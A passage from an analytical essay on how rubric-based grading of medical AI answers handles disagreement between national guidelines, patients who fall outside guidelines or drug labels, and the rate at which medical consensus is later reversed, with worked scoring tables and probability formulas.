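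The ACP's statement is further evidence that the disagreement is about more than facts. The ACP drew on the systematic reviews that the USPSTF had used, along with Canadian and European guidelines, and still settled on a starting age of 50. Part of the difference may be that the ACP trusts models less, which is a judgment about evidence rather than values. AgeX should narrow the factual dispute for women approaching 50, but it cannot determine how many false positives are acceptable to avert one death.

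### Two rubrics for the same question

Suppose a 43-year-old woman at average risk asks a chatbot whether she should start having mammograms, without mentioning where she lives. A "start now" answer recommends a mammogram every two years. A "wait" answer advises against routine screening before 50 but tells her she can have it if she wants it after weighing the benefits and harms.

In a hypothetical example, an American author writes a rubric from the USPSTF's grade B recommendation, and a Canadian author writes one from the 2024 Canadian draft guideline.

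| Criterion | American rubric | Canadian rubric |
|---|---|---|
| Recommends routine screening from 40 | +8 | −6 |
| Advises against routine screening before 50 | −6 | +8 |
| Explains false positives and overdiagnosis | +4 | +4 |
| Asks about family history and other risks | +3 | +3 |
| Tells her to have any lump or change checked | +3 | +3 |

Both answers meet the last three criteria. The scores below use the normalized reward formula and include one for an "open" answer, which explains the disagreement without recommending either course.

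| Answer | American rubric | Canadian rubric | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start now | 24/24 = 1.0 | 10/24 = 0.42 | 0.71 |
| Wait | 10/24 = 0.42 | 24/24 = 1.0 | 0.71 |
| Open | 16/24 = 0.67 | 16/24 = 0.67 | 0.67 |

Each country's ordinary advice loses 14 of the 24 points under the other country's rubric. The rubric writers disagree about which advice deserves the points, but an American and a Canadian grader could still agree on every verdict, unlike the HealthBench physicians who split over verdicts.

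The American author has a good reason for the +8, since a grade B means doctors should offer the service. The Canadian author's −6 is harder to defend, because the draft's recommendation is conditional and tells doctors to refer any informed woman who wants screening. But doctors sometimes overlook that kind of condition too. The Canadian task force mentions anecdotal reports that some had refused to refer women in their forties because of how they read its 2018 guideline.

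### An answer that leaves the choice to her

A good answer would tell this woman that expert bodies disagree and ask where she lives. It would then explain that if 1,000 women like her have regular mammograms for ten years, between 0.3 and 0.9 fewer will die of breast cancer, about 370 will have a false positive, about 55 of those will have a biopsy, and about 2 will be diagnosed with a cancer that would never have harmed them. It would also ask how she feels about those outcomes and whether anything raises her risk, because risk can vary widely among women. In Canada, for example, 21.4 per 100,000 Black women in their forties die of breast cancer each year, compared with 15.3 per 100,000 white women.

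This is close to what the Canadian draft and the ACP advise doctors to do, but the open answer still loses 8 points under both rubrics because it recommends neither course.

A rubric could reasonably require a recommendation, because many people who ask a doctor want advice, and an answer that only lists figures can leave a worried woman no better able to decide. The answer could instead give conditional advice, such as starting now if even a small reduction in the risk of dying matters most to her, or waiting if she would find false positives and biopsies hard to bear. That is guidance, but a strict grader would probably still mark "recommends routine screening from 40" as not met.

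Rewording the criterion would avoid this. If each author gave the 8 points for accurately reporting what the national body advises, an open answer that described both positions would score 24/24 under both rubrics. Each author could add a separate criterion for helping the woman reach a decision.

With the original wording, training on both rubrics would favor answers that pick a side. If nothing in the question shows which rubric will apply, the model can only improve its average score. Let *P* be the points for the local advice and *N* the size of the penalty for the opposite advice. An answer that picks a side earns *P* + *N* under one rubric and nothing under the other, for an average of (*P* + *N*)/2. The open answer earns *N* under both. It therefore scores higher only if *N* is greater than *P*, meaning that authors penalize the wrong recommendation more heavily than they reward the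 right one. (Scoring by the share of an expert panel that accepts an answer, which a later section covers, changes this calculation.)

The mix of rubric authors matters even more. If Americans wrote four-fifths of the rubrics for such questions, the "start now" answer would average 0.88, the open answer 0.67 and the "wait" answer 0.53. With β at 0.1, the plain objective from the beta-blocker example would multiply the odds of "start now" relative to the open answer by about 9. Women in Canada and Britain would then mostly get American advice, perhaps without knowing it was American.

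### Criteria written for one country

One remedy is to write separate criteria for each country. ClinConsensus, the Chinese benchmark mentioned earlier, does this for China. Zheng and colleagues had 141 physicians build its 2,500 cases, each with 30 equally weighted criteria. The criteria cover guidelines, local practice and compliance with local regulations. Senior clinicians audited about a fifth of the cases that remained after screening, partly for agreement with Chinese and international guidelines, but that instruction doesn't cover conflicts between the two. Zheng and colleagues caution that anyone using the benchmark for another health system would need to validate it again.

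The case for local criteria is strong because approved drugs, emergency numbers and routes to care differ between countries, and a woman cannot follow advice to accept a screening invitation if her health service does not send one. When Hisada and colleagues adapted HealthBench for Japan, they replaced American blood pressure stages with Japanese ones, for instance, and changed some drugs to those used in Japan. Among the criteria they modified, 17.7% of verdicts differed between the translated and localized versions, compared with 7.3% when the same material was graded again. Yet the ranking of the 18 models stayed much the same (Kendall's tau, which is 1 for identical rankings, was 0.82). A translated rubric may therefore be good enough for comparing models but not for training them, because training depends on the scores of individual answers.

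*Filling the clinical gaps in the benchmark*, an earlier study by the same group (Hisada, Endo and colleagues, 2025), used a language model to classify all 5,000 HealthBench cases by whether they suited Japan. It found that 82% of the conversations were suitable unchanged, but only 39% of the rubrics were. Much of that difference may not reflect medical disagreement, because a rubric could count as needing adjustment even if it only needed a new helpline number. The model rated about 4% of the rubrics as entirely inapplicable.

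Adapting criteria can take less work than writing them from scratch. In the later project, specialists accepted a language model's proposed version for 81% of the criteria and fully rewrote only 4%. But a developer serving many countries would have to repeat the process for each one and update every version as guidelines changed.

Local criteria also work only if the model has the user's location. If most of the English questions in its training came with American rubrics, the model could learn to treat English as a sign that American advice applies, which would mislead a woman in Toronto or London. The country alone may not be enough, because a Canadian woman may live in a province that offers screening from 40 despite the national draft, and an American woman's doctor may follow the ACP instead of the USPSTF.

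Separate criteria for each country can also preserve a country's mistakes. If British and Israeli authors had written peanut rubrics in 2005 based on what parents in their own countries usually did, both sets would have matched local practice, but models trained on the British set would have learned to recommend the more harmful course.

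## Two patients whose treatment departed from the guideline or drug label

Rubrics can also penalize a defensible answer when experts agree on what to advise a group but one patient doesn't fit it. Kaul and Khurshid, who audited HealthBench Professional, take two such patients from published case reports. An elderly woman's doctors reduced a drug that is usually increased in heart failure. A younger woman's pancreatitis cleared up on a cystic fibrosis drug, although she did not have cystic fibrosis. No later trial overturned the standard advice in either case, so the argument for departing from it rests on facts about the patient.

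### Swelling caused by a heart drug

The 87-year-old woman had chronic heart failure, an irregular heart rhythm, high blood pressure and low potassium. She took diltiazem, which relaxes blood vessels and slows the heart, and metoprolol, a beta-blocker. She also took furosemide (a diuretic that makes the kidneys remove fluid), potassium and aspirin, but not reliably. Her feet were swollen and her gait was unsteady. A scan had just shown that her ejection fraction had fallen below 40%.

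Swollen feet in a patient like this usually suggest that her heart failure is worsening and fluid is building up. But swelling is also a common side effect of diltiazem, according to StatPearls, a medical reference. Ha, Meyer and colleagues report in *Optimizing Medications in Patients with Cardiovascular Disease* that diltiazem was a cause of this woman's swelling. Worsening swelling had led to a prescription for furosemide, which had led to one for potassium. Doctors call this a prescribing cascade, in which someone mistakes a drug's side effect for a new illness and prescribes another drug to treat it.

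Her physician replaced diltiazem with losartan, a blood pressure drug also used in heart failure. The physician also reduced her furosemide and switched her to a once-daily form of metoprolol, so that she had fewer pills to take. Her symptoms improved notably.

Kaul and Khurshid put her case to OpenEvidence, an AI service that answers clinicians' questions from guidelines and medical papers. It recommended raising furosemide from 40 mg to 80 mg a day or more, adding spironolactone and an SGLT2 inhibitor (two standard heart failure drugs), and considering sacubitril-valsartan. The printed answer doesn't mention diltiazem, so following it would have left her on a drug that contributed to her swelling. Kaul and Khurshid overlook the answer's advice to counsel her about taking her medicines, but the plan would also have added at least two drugs.

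### What a guideline-based rubric would charge

A cardiologist writing a rubric for this case would reasonably start from the ejection fraction. Diuretics relieve fluid overload, and the standard drugs reduce hospital admissions and deaths. Cutting a diuretic could be dangerous if the swelling did come from her heart.

In this invented rubric, the author knows that diltiazem is unsuitable for her but assumes that the swelling comes from heart failure.

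| Criterion | Weight | Her physician's plan | OpenEvidence's answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stops diltiazem | +8 | 8 | 0 |
| Prescribes a suitable beta-blocker and losartan or a similar drug | +6 | 6 | 6 |
| Adds spironolactone and an SGLT2 inhibitor | +5 | 0 | 5 |
| Increases the diuretic | +5 | 0 | 5 |
| Avoids reducing the diuretic while she is swollen | +6 | 0 | 6 |
| Total out of 30 | | 14 | 22 |
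| Reward | | 0.47 | 0.73 |

The plan that helped her gets a much lower score than the plan that missed the cause, even though the rubric gives the most weight to stopping diltiazem. If the rubric's author had overlooked diltiazem altogether, the gap would be wider, with the plan that helped her scoring 0.27 and the other 1.0.

Replacing the two diuretic lines with 5 points for checking whether a drug is causing the swelling would reverse the ranking. The physician's plan would score 19/24, or 0.79, and OpenEvidence's answer 11/24, or 0.46. The physician would still lose 5 points for not adding the two standard drugs. That seems fair unless the plan includes a reason, such as first seeing whether the patient can manage a simpler regimen.

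### Part of the plan was already standard

Stopping diltiazem probably did not depart from the standard of care. Skyscape gives two reasons not to use calcium channel blockers, the class that includes diltiazem, in patients with a reduced ejection fraction. The drugs weaken the heart muscle, and patients taking them did badly in some trials. Ha and colleagues also report that, apart from the swelling, diltiazem was no longer appropriate because her heart failure had progressed.

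Another AI tool, ChatGPT for Clinicians, also recommended stopping or tapering diltiazem because of her low ejection fraction, citing drug-label information. It advised simplifying her regimen and warned against raising the diuretic dose aggressively in an 87-year-old with low potassium and an unsteady gait. But it did not identify the cascade or suggest reducing furosemide. A third tool, ChatGPT for Healthcare, also missed the cascade and suggested temporarily increasing furosemide.

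OpenEvidence therefore seems to have failed to apply existing guidance when it didn't mention diltiazem, so the case is weaker evidence against guidelines than Kaul and Khurshid suggest. The actual departure was reducing the furosemide and holding off on the additional drugs.

Even the reduction has some professional support. Kaul and Khurshid write that guidelines don't address prescribing cascades, but the American Academy of Family Physicians (AAFP) has published advice on them. According to that advice, the best course is to stop the drug causing the side effect if a suitable alternative exists. A rubric author who consulted it would write a different criterion from one who consulted only a heart failure guideline.

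It can be hard to tell whether a cascade has occurred. *Patient and provider perspectives on the development and resolution of prescribing cascades* describes an 86-year-old man taking furosemide and amlodipine, another calcium channel blocker. His family physician believed he had started furosemide first, for heart failure, although his chart listed no reason for the drug. The people interviewed about his case reached little consensus. An answer that recommends reducing the diuretic is therefore defensible only if it also recommends checking when each drug was started and watching for fluid buildup afterward.

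Doctors often seem not to consider that a drug may have caused a patient's swelling. In *Decision-Making and Downstream Outcomes of the Gabapentinoid-Diuretic Prescribing Cascade*, Growdon, Tjota and colleagues (2025) studied 120 older veterans who may have received a diuretic for swelling caused by gabapentin or a similar drug. Their clinicians almost never recorded considering a side effect. *Magnitude of and Characteristics Associated With the Treatment of Calcium Channel Blocker–Induced Lower-Extremity Edema With Loop Diuretics* compared how many patients started a diuretic like furosemide in the six months before and after starting a calcium channel blocker related to diltiazem. The adjusted ratio of after to before was 1.88, compared with 1.12 for two other types of blood pressure drug used as a control. Prescribing a diuretic for drug-induced swelling is evidently common, so the argument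 doesn't depend on one woman's recovery.

These findings also suggest that a rubric author could simply overlook the cascade. Many authors, if shown the physician's reasoning, would probably add a line to credit it. The lost points would then come from an oversight that better drafting could fix. Only an author who still insisted on more diuretic would be penalizing a valid non-consensus answer.

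### A recovery outside the approved use

Ivacaftor improves the function of CFTR, a protein channel that lets chloride out of cells. In the pancreas, CFTR helps keep digestive fluids thin enough to flow. People with cystic fibrosis have faults in both copies of the CFTR gene, while carriers have a fault in only one. The drug's US label, Vertex's *Highlights of Prescribing Information*, covers only patients with cystic fibrosis.

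In *Idiopathic chronic pancreatitis treated with ivacaftor in a CFTR carrier*, Tang, Cruz and Konczal describe a woman who had been hospitalized for pancreatitis nine times in a year. (Kaul and Khurshid give her age as 28.) She had a rare metabolic disorder that raises the risk of pancreatitis, and she carried the R668C variant in one copy of her CFTR gene. After she started ivacaftor, her symptoms resolved and she needed less pain medication. Scans showed the inflammation had cleared, and she had no further hospital stays for pancreatitis.

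The treatment was defensible before anyone knew it would work. Carriers are about four times as likely as other people to develop chronic pancreatitis without a known cause, and laboratory studies had shown that ivacaftor improves the function of the R668C variant. The condition has no specific drug treatment, and she was not a candidate for surgery. Her doctors obtained the drug through compassionate use, which allows treatment outside a drug's approved uses when a patient has few options. The case for treatment was weaker because she had declined two tests that could have shown whether her CFTR channels were working poorly.

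A rubric author would still have good reason to penalize recommending ivacaftor here. Regulators review drug labels, and a chatbot that freely suggested drugs for unapproved uses would expose many patients to side effects for no benefit.

### An answer key built from the label

Kaul and Khurshid turned her case into a multiple-choice question about how useful ivacaftor would be for her pancreatitis. The options were contraindicated, effective with high certainty, effective with low certainty, and ineffective. They count "effective, with low certainty" as correct.

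They then tested whether "ineffective" could pass as the official answer under the automated checks for RxQA, a 2025 benchmark of questions that a language model generated mainly from drug labels. In one check, a model is given the label, the question and the proposed answer, and must judge whether the answer is correct. In the other, a model must judge whether any of the remaining options is also correct. "Ineffective" passed both checks with Gemini 1.5 Flash, the model that RxQA's developers used, and with two newer Gemini models.

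The label doesn't cover this use, and the model wrongly inferred from this that the drug wouldn't work. It also wrote that the label did not list R668C among the variants that respond to ivacaftor. The August 2023 label does list it, so the model either misread the label or had an earlier version. A correct reading might not have changed the model's answer. When Kaul and Khurshid repeated the test with Trikafta, a combination that contains ivacaftor, the model noted that the label lists R668C as responsive in laboratory tests but still approved "ineffective".

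Kaul and Khurshid ran two follow-up tests to see whether the model or its source material was at fault. When they attached the published case report along with the label, Gemini chose "effective, with low certainty". They then invented a patient who should not benefit, a 42-year-old man who drank heavily and had a normal CFTR gene. With the same two documents attached, Gemini answered "ineffective". The newer models matched these answers in both tests.

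Kaul and Khurshid conclude that Gemini could reason about the cases and that the error came from treating the drug label as complete. The tests support this, but they were easy, because the woman in the question closely matched the one in the attached report and the man differed from her in almost every relevant way. A harder test would use a carrier whose variant does not respond to ivacaftor, or one who also drinks heavily.

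The experiment also left out a step in RxQA's procedure, in which pharmacists revised the questions after the automated checks. A pharmacist might have caught this error. TreatmentPC, a similar benchmark, had no pharmacist review. The result therefore shows a weakness in the automated checks, but it does not show that either benchmark contains a wrong answer.

On a multiple-choice test, an answer that supports trying ivacaftor would receive no credit. With a rubric, how many points it lost would depend on the wording. Suppose 6 of 24 points are for stating that ivacaftor is not approved for pancreatitis. An answer could say so, then explain why a specialist might request it for this woman, and still earn all 24. If the criterion instead required stating that the drug would not work, the same answer would score 18/24, or 0.75.

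### Why guidelines and labels leave these patients out

The simple decision trees in guidelines branch mostly on the patient's present condition, such as the diagnosis and the ejection fraction. A prescribing cascade also depends on the patient's history. Two patients with the same diagnoses and the same five drugs can need opposite changes because they started the drugs in a different order, and there are 120 possible orders. Fixing a cascade also means undoing an earlier decision, whereas guidelines mostly describe what to do next. Kaul and Khurshid add that guidelines rarely offer an alternative for patients who don't take their medicines as prescribed.

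Guidelines also tend to start from a diagnosis. A heart failure guideline can help a doctor treat swelling caused by heart failure, but the doctor has to consider other causes before applying it.

Drug labels set legal limits on how a manufacturer may market a drug, so they omit off-label uses like the younger woman's, meaning uses for a condition or patient outside the approval. Doctors may still prescribe off-label. Kaul and Khurshid write that such use makes up 30% to 80% of all medication use in some fields, citing a review of prescribing for children. They also note that several American courts have held that labels do not represent a standard of care. A label is a good source for a criterion about doses or known risks, but it cannot support a criterion that an unapproved use is ineffective.

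### How much the two recoveries prove

Doctors are more likely to publish a surprising recovery than a failed experiment. Suppose 20 doctors each give one patient an unapproved drug that does nothing, and each patient has a 10% chance of recovering anyway. There is an 88% chance that at least one patient recovers, and readers will hear about that patient rather than the others.

The woman's recovery is also less conclusive than it first appears. The report covers 109 days on ivacaftor, according to Mission: Cure's *CFTR Modulators in Pancreatitis*. At nine hospital stays a year, she would have had about 2.7 in that time. If the stays occurred at random, she would have had about a 7% chance of having none. The true chance was probably higher, because patients tend to get new treatments after an unusually bad year, and many would have improved somewhat anyway. The scans and blood tests make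 a real effect more likely, but Tang and colleagues say more patients are needed to prove that ivacaftor works for this condition.

Later reports are encouraging, though none is a randomized trial. Mission: Cure, an advocacy group whose affiliate has funded research in this area, describes one study of 32 children whose rate of pancreatitis attacks fell by 85% on ivacaftor or related drugs, and another of 10 adults whose rate fell by 73%. Neither study had a control group, so both could overstate the benefit. *Resolution of recurrent pancreatitis and nutritional recovery with CFTR modulator therapy* (Jose, 2026) describes a young man with one CFTR mutation who had no more pancreatitis over 19 months on a combination containing ivacaftor, but it still calls the role of these drugs outside cystic fibrosis "not well defined".

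One patient can provide stronger evidence if doctors stop a drug and restart it. *The effect of CFTR modulators on a cystic fibrosis patient* (Johns and Rowe, 2019) describes a patient whose recurrent pancreatitis improved on ivacaftor. Mission: Cure adds that the pancreatitis returned when the patient stopped the drug and improved again when the patient restarted it. Chance is a much less likely explanation for that pattern than for a single improvement. However, this patient did have cystic fibrosis.

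Ivacaftor may also harm some patients. *Pancreatitis in A Patient with Cystic Fibrosis Taking Ivacaftor* (Petrocheilou, Kaditis and Loukou, 2020) describes an adolescent who developed pancreatitis after the drug partly restored a pancreas that had stopped producing enough digestive enzymes. The woman in Tang and colleagues' report had normal stool fats, which suggests that her pancreas was still producing enough enzymes, so this risk probably applied less to her. A model that learned only that ivacaftor helps pancreatitis could give dangerous advice to a patient like this adolescent.

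Kaul and Khurshid acknowledge that their examples are borderline and involve considerable scientific uncertainty. They argue that their burden of proof is unusually high, because they can expose a flaw only where both the official document and the model missed published evidence. This is a fair reason to use case reports to show that an answer key can be wrong, but it doesn't show how often keys are wrong. It also doesn't support their broader call to train models on patient outcomes, which needs evidence from many more patients.

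## How often an answer that departs from consensus is right

The cases so far all involved departures that an expert could defend, so they do not show how often departures in general are right. A rubric that penalizes every departure does little harm if nearly all of a model's departures are mistakes, but if half are right, it trains the model to drop as many good answers as bad ones. Nobody has measured the rate directly, but trials of established treatments give some idea of how often the consensus is wrong.

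### Trials of established practices

*A comprehensive review of randomized clinical trials in three medical journals* (Herrera-Perez, Haslam and colleagues, 2019) covered JAMA and the Lancet from 2003 to 2017 and the New England Journal of Medicine from 2011 to 2017. Of 7,036 original articles, 3,017 reported randomized trials of a medical practice. The team excluded 1,373 trials of treatments that doctors used only in research, and 1,229 in which an established practice did well or the result was unclear. In the remaining 415, an established practice did no better than an older or lesser alternative. Systematic reviews contradicted 19 of these findings, which left 396 medical reversals.

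National guidelines recommended compression stockings to prevent blood clots in stroke patients' legs. In a trial of about 2,500 patients, clots developed in 10.0% of those assigned thigh-length stockings and 10.5% of those who were not. Adverse events affected 5% of the stocking group and 1% of the other group. A model that had advised against the stockings a few years earlier would have lost points on a guideline-based rubric even though it was right, perhaps only by luck.

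The 396 reversals make up 24% of the 1,644 trials of established practices. They make up 13% of all 3,017 trials, but that total includes trials of new treatments, which had no established use to reverse.

Other surveys give quite different rates. *A decade of reversal*, an earlier project by some of the same researchers, covered the New England Journal of Medicine from 2001 to 2010. *The frequency of medical reversals in a cross-sectional analysis* covered leading cancer journals from 2009 to 2018.

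| Survey | Studies of established practices | Reversals | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| *A decade of reversal* (2013) | 363 | 146 | 40% |
| Herrera-Perez and colleagues | 1,644 | 396 | 24% |
| *The frequency of medical reversals in a cross-sectional analysis* | 495 | 64 | 13% |

The 2013 survey also found that 138 of the 363 articles (38%) reaffirmed the established practice they tested, and another 79 were inconclusive. When a study in that journal reached a clear result, it was about as likely to contradict the practice as to reaffirm it.

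These percentages don't measure the chance that a given guideline recommendation is wrong, because researchers seldom test a practice that nobody doubts. No ethics committee would approve a trial that withheld insulin from people with type 1 diabetes, for example. Suppose medicine had 1,000 established practices, researchers doubted 100 of them enough to run a trial, and 24 failed. The failure rate would be 24% among the tested practices. The overall rate could be as low as 2.4% if none of the 900 untested practices would fail, or much higher if many of them would. Herrera-Perez and colleagues add that editors' decisions about what to publish could have affected their list.

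They also defined "established" broadly. A practice qualified if a guideline recommended it or if people used it outside trials, so the list includes wearable activity trackers for weight loss. In the trial, people with a tracker lost 3.5 kg over two years, compared with 5.9 kg for those without one. Many reversals may therefore not involve a recommendation that a rubric author would have copied.

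A trial can also fail to show a benefit that exists. The list includes mammograms from age 40 because of the UK Age trial's 2006 results. Breast cancer deaths were 17% lower in the group invited for screening, but the confidence interval ran from 34% lower to 4% higher. That result is compatible with a worthwhile benefit, so counting it as a case of the consensus being wrong means taking a side in the dispute over screening women in their forties.

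A reversal also supports a departure from consensus only if the answer recommended doing less or keeping to the older treatment. The stroke trial would not support a model's recommendation of some other unproven device instead of the stockings.

The trials are more informative about departures that experts already take seriously. Researchers run them when it is uncertain which treatment is better, so the results should be hard to predict. *New treatments versus established treatments in randomized trials*, published by Cochrane, an organization that produces systematic reviews, examined 743 publicly funded trials with 297,744 patients. Slightly more than half of the new treatments did better than the established ones, and few did much better. If an answer recommends a treatment that is about to be tested in such a trial, a reasonable starting estimate is an even chance that it is better than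 the established one.

In the New England Journal survey, by contrast, new practices beat the standard of care in 756 of 981 articles, or 77%. The difference may reflect which trials companies fund and which results a leading journal publishes. In any case, most of a model's departures from consensus, such as a tenfold dosing error, would never lead to a trial.

### How long recommendations last, and what supports them

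Guideline revisions come closer to measuring how often written consensus is wrong. The American College of Cardiology's *Study Assesses Strength of Clinical Practice Guidelines Over Time* (2014) describes how Mark Neuman and colleagues tracked 619 class I recommendations from 11 American cardiology guidelines, published between 1998 and 2007, into the next edition of each. The guideline panels had kept 80.0%, downgraded or reversed 9.2%, and omitted 10.8%.

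The 9.2% is probably the most relevant figure for a rubric author, but it is a rough guide. A panel that downgrades a recommendation may still think most patients should have the treatment, and a panel may omit one because it has become too obvious to print. Keeping a recommendation does not prove it right either, as the dispute over beta-blockers shows.

Panels retained 90.5% of recommendations supported by multiple randomized trials, 81% of those supported by one trial or by observational data, and 73.7% of those supported only by opinion. The retention rate also ranged from 15.4% to 94.1% between guidelines, so readers can infer little about any one subject from an average.

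Few guideline recommendations have the best supporting evidence. In *Levels of Evidence Supporting American College of Cardiology/American Heart Association*, Fanaroff, Califf and colleagues (2019) classified 6,329 recommendations in 51 American and European cardiology guidelines.

| Evidence behind the recommendation | American | European |
|---|---|---|
| Multiple randomized trials, or one large one (level A) | 8.5% | 14.2% |
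| One randomized trial, or observational studies (level B) | 50.0% | 31.0% |
| Expert opinion only (level C) | 41.5% | 54.8% |

Rubric authors are most likely to use the firmest recommendations, which tell doctors to do something or avoid it. The evidence for these is only a little better. Of these recommendations in the American guidelines, 12.9% had level A evidence and 38.2% had only expert opinion. The share with level A evidence had not grown since the previous editions. *Rigour of Development of European Society of Cardiology, American College of Cardiology*, a later survey of 76 cardiology guidelines from 2013 to 2024, found that 46% of recommendations still depended solely on expert opinion.

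A recommendation with thin evidence can still be right. Some advice is so sensible that nobody would fund a trial of it, and about three-quarters of the opinion-based recommendations in Neuman's study were retained in later guidelines. But a criterion based on opinion alone leaves more room for a good answer to depart from it.

### Working out the probability

Even if the consensus is usually right, a departing answer could be likely or unlikely to be right, depending on how accurate the model is. Suppose each question has two possible answers, one of them right, and the consensus is right on 95% of questions, which is plausible for strong recommendations given Neuman's figures. Suppose also that the model is just as likely to be wrong when the consensus is right as when it is wrong.

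Out of 10,000 questions, the consensus is right on 9,500 and wrong on 500. A model with 80% accuracy gets 80% of each group right. It corrects the consensus on 400 questions and makes 1,900 mistakes where the consensus is right. Of its 2,300 departures from the consensus, 400, or 17%, are right.

For the general case, let *c* be the accuracy of the consensus and *m* the accuracy of the model. With two possible answers, the model departs only when exactly one of them is right. The chance that the model is right and the consensus wrong is *m*(1 − *c*), and the chance of the opposite is *c*(1 − *m*). So

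$$P(\text{right}\mid\text{departs}) = \frac{m(1-c)}{m(1-c)+c(1-m)}$$

With *c* at 95%, the formula gives the following results.

| Model's accuracy | Departures in 10,000 questions | Right | Chance that a departure is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 2,300 | 400 | 17% |
| 95% | 950 | 475 | 50% |
| 99% | 590 | 495 | 84% |

A departure is as likely to be right as wrong when *m*(1 − *c*) = *c*(1 − *m*), which simplifies to *m* = *c*. This means the model and the consensus are equally accurate, whatever their level of accuracy. A model's departures will usually be right if it is more accurate than the consensus and wrong if it is less accurate.

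The same penalty can therefore go from helpful to harmful as models improve. A rubric that penalizes every departure pushes the 80% model in the right direction 83% of the time, but pushes the 99% model in the wrong direction 84% of the time.

The result depends on how often the consensus is right. If it is right on only 90% of questions, the chance that a departing answer is right rises to 31% for the 80% model, 68% for the 95% model and 92% for the 99% model. Allowing more than two answers matters less. The model and the consensus can then give different wrong answers, but even if they did so every time both were wrong, the figures in the table would fall only to 17%, 49% and 83%.

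Both accuracies must also refer to the same questions. A model may score 99% on licensing exams and do no better than chance on whether to continue a beta-blocker after the first year, so the exam score is irrelevant to that question. A departure is also more likely to be right if the answer cites a large trial published after the guideline than if it gives no reason, but the formula averages over both cases.

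A rubric that accepts only the consensus answer as correct in effect sets *c* to 1. The formula then gives zero for any model, however accurate, because every departure counts as an error.

### When models and experts make the same mistakes

Models' errors are unlikely to be independent of experts' errors, because models learn from the same journals, textbooks and guidelines that experts read. A mistake that experts picked up from the literature will probably appear in a model's answers too.

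Let *b* be the chance that the model and the consensus are both wrong. The model then corrects the consensus with probability (1 − *c*) − *b* and makes an error of its own with probability (1 − *m*) − *b*. The formula becomes

$$P(\text{right}\mid\text{departs}) = \frac{(1-c)-b}{(1-c)+(1-m)-2b}$$

The break-even point is still equal accuracy, since *b* is subtracted from both sides. The number of departures does change, and so does the chance that a departure is right, except at the break-even point.

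Suppose each model repeats 80% of the consensus's mistakes, so that it corrects only 100 of the 500. The model with 80% accuracy now departs from consensus 1,700 times and is right in 100 of those cases, or 6% instead of 17%. The model with 95% accuracy is still right in half of its departures, but it departs on only 200 questions instead of 950, so a rubric's penalties for departing would rarely affect it.

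A model that repeats 80% of the consensus's errors cannot be 99% accurate, because those errors alone would give it 400 mistakes in 10,000 questions, and a 99% accurate model makes only 100. Its accuracy could not exceed 96%, even if it answered every other question correctly. If it also made mistakes on 1% of the questions that the consensus gets right, it would depart from the consensus 195 times and be right in 100 of those cases, or 51%. With independent errors, the same 1% rate gave 84%.

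So better reasoning alone may not make a model's dissent worth considering. The model also has to recognize where the literature is wrong, for example by giving a new trial more weight than the many older papers it contradicts.

### Departures that are out of date

A model can also depart from the current consensus for a bad reason, such as repeating a former one. For example, a model that told parents in 2018 to withhold peanut until age three would have departed from American guidelines only because its advice was out of date.

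In *Facts Fade Fast*, Vladika, Dhaini and Matthes (2025) tested whether models give outdated medical verdicts, using questions from Cochrane's systematic reviews. Cochrane had reviewed 1,535 questions more than once, and its verdict had changed for 512 of them. In 2011, for instance, reviewers found too little evidence to say whether long-term antibiotics prevent repeated urinary infections in children. By 2019, they had concluded that the drugs may help a little. Eight models had to label each claim as supported, refuted or lacking enough evidence, without looking anything up. They gave the outdated verdict in 32% to 41% of answers.

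That is weaker evidence of stale knowledge than it sounds. With three possible verdicts, random guessing would produce the outdated one a third of the time. Six of the eight models matched the old verdicts slightly better than the new ones, but two did the reverse. The most common change was from "not enough evidence" to a firm answer, which means many of the old verdicts were statements of uncertainty rather than advice that later proved wrong.

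Two other findings from the project are more convincing. On the full set of 16,501 questions, the average score of five models was lower for every year after 2016 than for any earlier year, although their training data ran to 2023. Vladika and colleagues also searched the public training data of one model, OLMo 2, and found that older reviews appeared more often than recent ones. Older findings have had longer to spread through websites and later papers, so a model trained on that text will encounter a superseded recommendation many times before the new one.

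*Assessing and Mitigating Medical Knowledge Drift and Conflicts in Large Language Models* (Wu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) found that some models accept both old and new advice. GPT-4o endorsed current recommendations 90% of the time but rejected "outdated" versions only 39.5% of the time. However, the researchers wrote the outdated versions, so the models could not have memorized them as former guidelines. The result may show that the models tend to agree with whatever recommendation the question contains.

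These were all older models, and a developer can give a model the current guideline instead of relying on its memory, which helps but does not solve the problem. In *Large language models show systematic failures in incorporating evolving medical knowledge*, Zeng, Zhan and colleagues (2026) built ChronoEvo, a set of 1,709 changes between successive editions of guidelines. In the main test, each of 14 models was given the old recommendation and the new edition's supporting evidence, and was asked to write the updated recommendation. Another model, GPT-5, judged the results.

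| Model | Recognized the change | Clinically correct | Fully incorporated the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol (strongest) | 98.0% | 91.6% | 77.9% |
| Qwen3-4B (small open model) | 90.8% | 80.2% | 58.5% |

An answer fully incorporated a change only if it included every clinically important part, such as the dose, the threshold or which patients qualify. Two physicians reviewed 300 of the answers and found 144 incomplete, but only 61 of those were clinically wrong. The 8.4% of GPT-5.6 Sol's answers that were not clinically correct cannot count as informed dissent, because the task was to state what the new guidance recommended.

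Qwen3-4B kept outdated content in 10.7% of cases where the panel had changed the strength or certainty of a recommendation, compared with 3.0% where the panel had added a new one. Such changes turn a firm instruction into an option, so a model that misses them will be too rigid. Telling Qwen3-4B to put the new evidence first reduced outdated content overall from 5.9% to 4.3%, but barely changed the share of complete answers.

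Soon after a guideline changes, many answers that depart from it are likely to repeat the old advice. Such an answer is right only if the panel made a mistake in revising the guideline, and panels usually revise because they have seen better evidence, so it is appropriate to penalize most of these answers. A grader could identify many of them by checking the previous edition, and so distinguish them from answers that use evidence newer than the guideline.

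### What it means to outscore physicians

Models now score higher than physicians on rubrics that physicians wrote, which might seem to show that they have passed the break-even point. The Decoder's *OpenAI says its new ChatGPT for Clinicians outperforms doctors on clinical tasks* reports that physicians' answers scored 43.7 on HealthBench Professional, even with unlimited time and web access. GPT-5.4 scored 48.1, and 59.0 inside ChatGPT for Clinicians, a version of the chatbot built for medical work. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro roughly tied with the physicians at 43.8.

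The result shows that these models match the written consensus better than an individual physician does, but not whether they can improve on that consensus. Three hypothetical models illustrate the difference. As before, the consensus is right on 9,500 of 10,000 questions, and the rubric gives credit only for the consensus answer.

| Model | Rubric score | Answers that are actually right |
|---|---|---|
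| Always gives the consensus answer | 100% | 95% |
| Departs 400 times and is right in 300 | 96% | 97% |
| Departs 400 times and is right in 50 | 96% | 92% |

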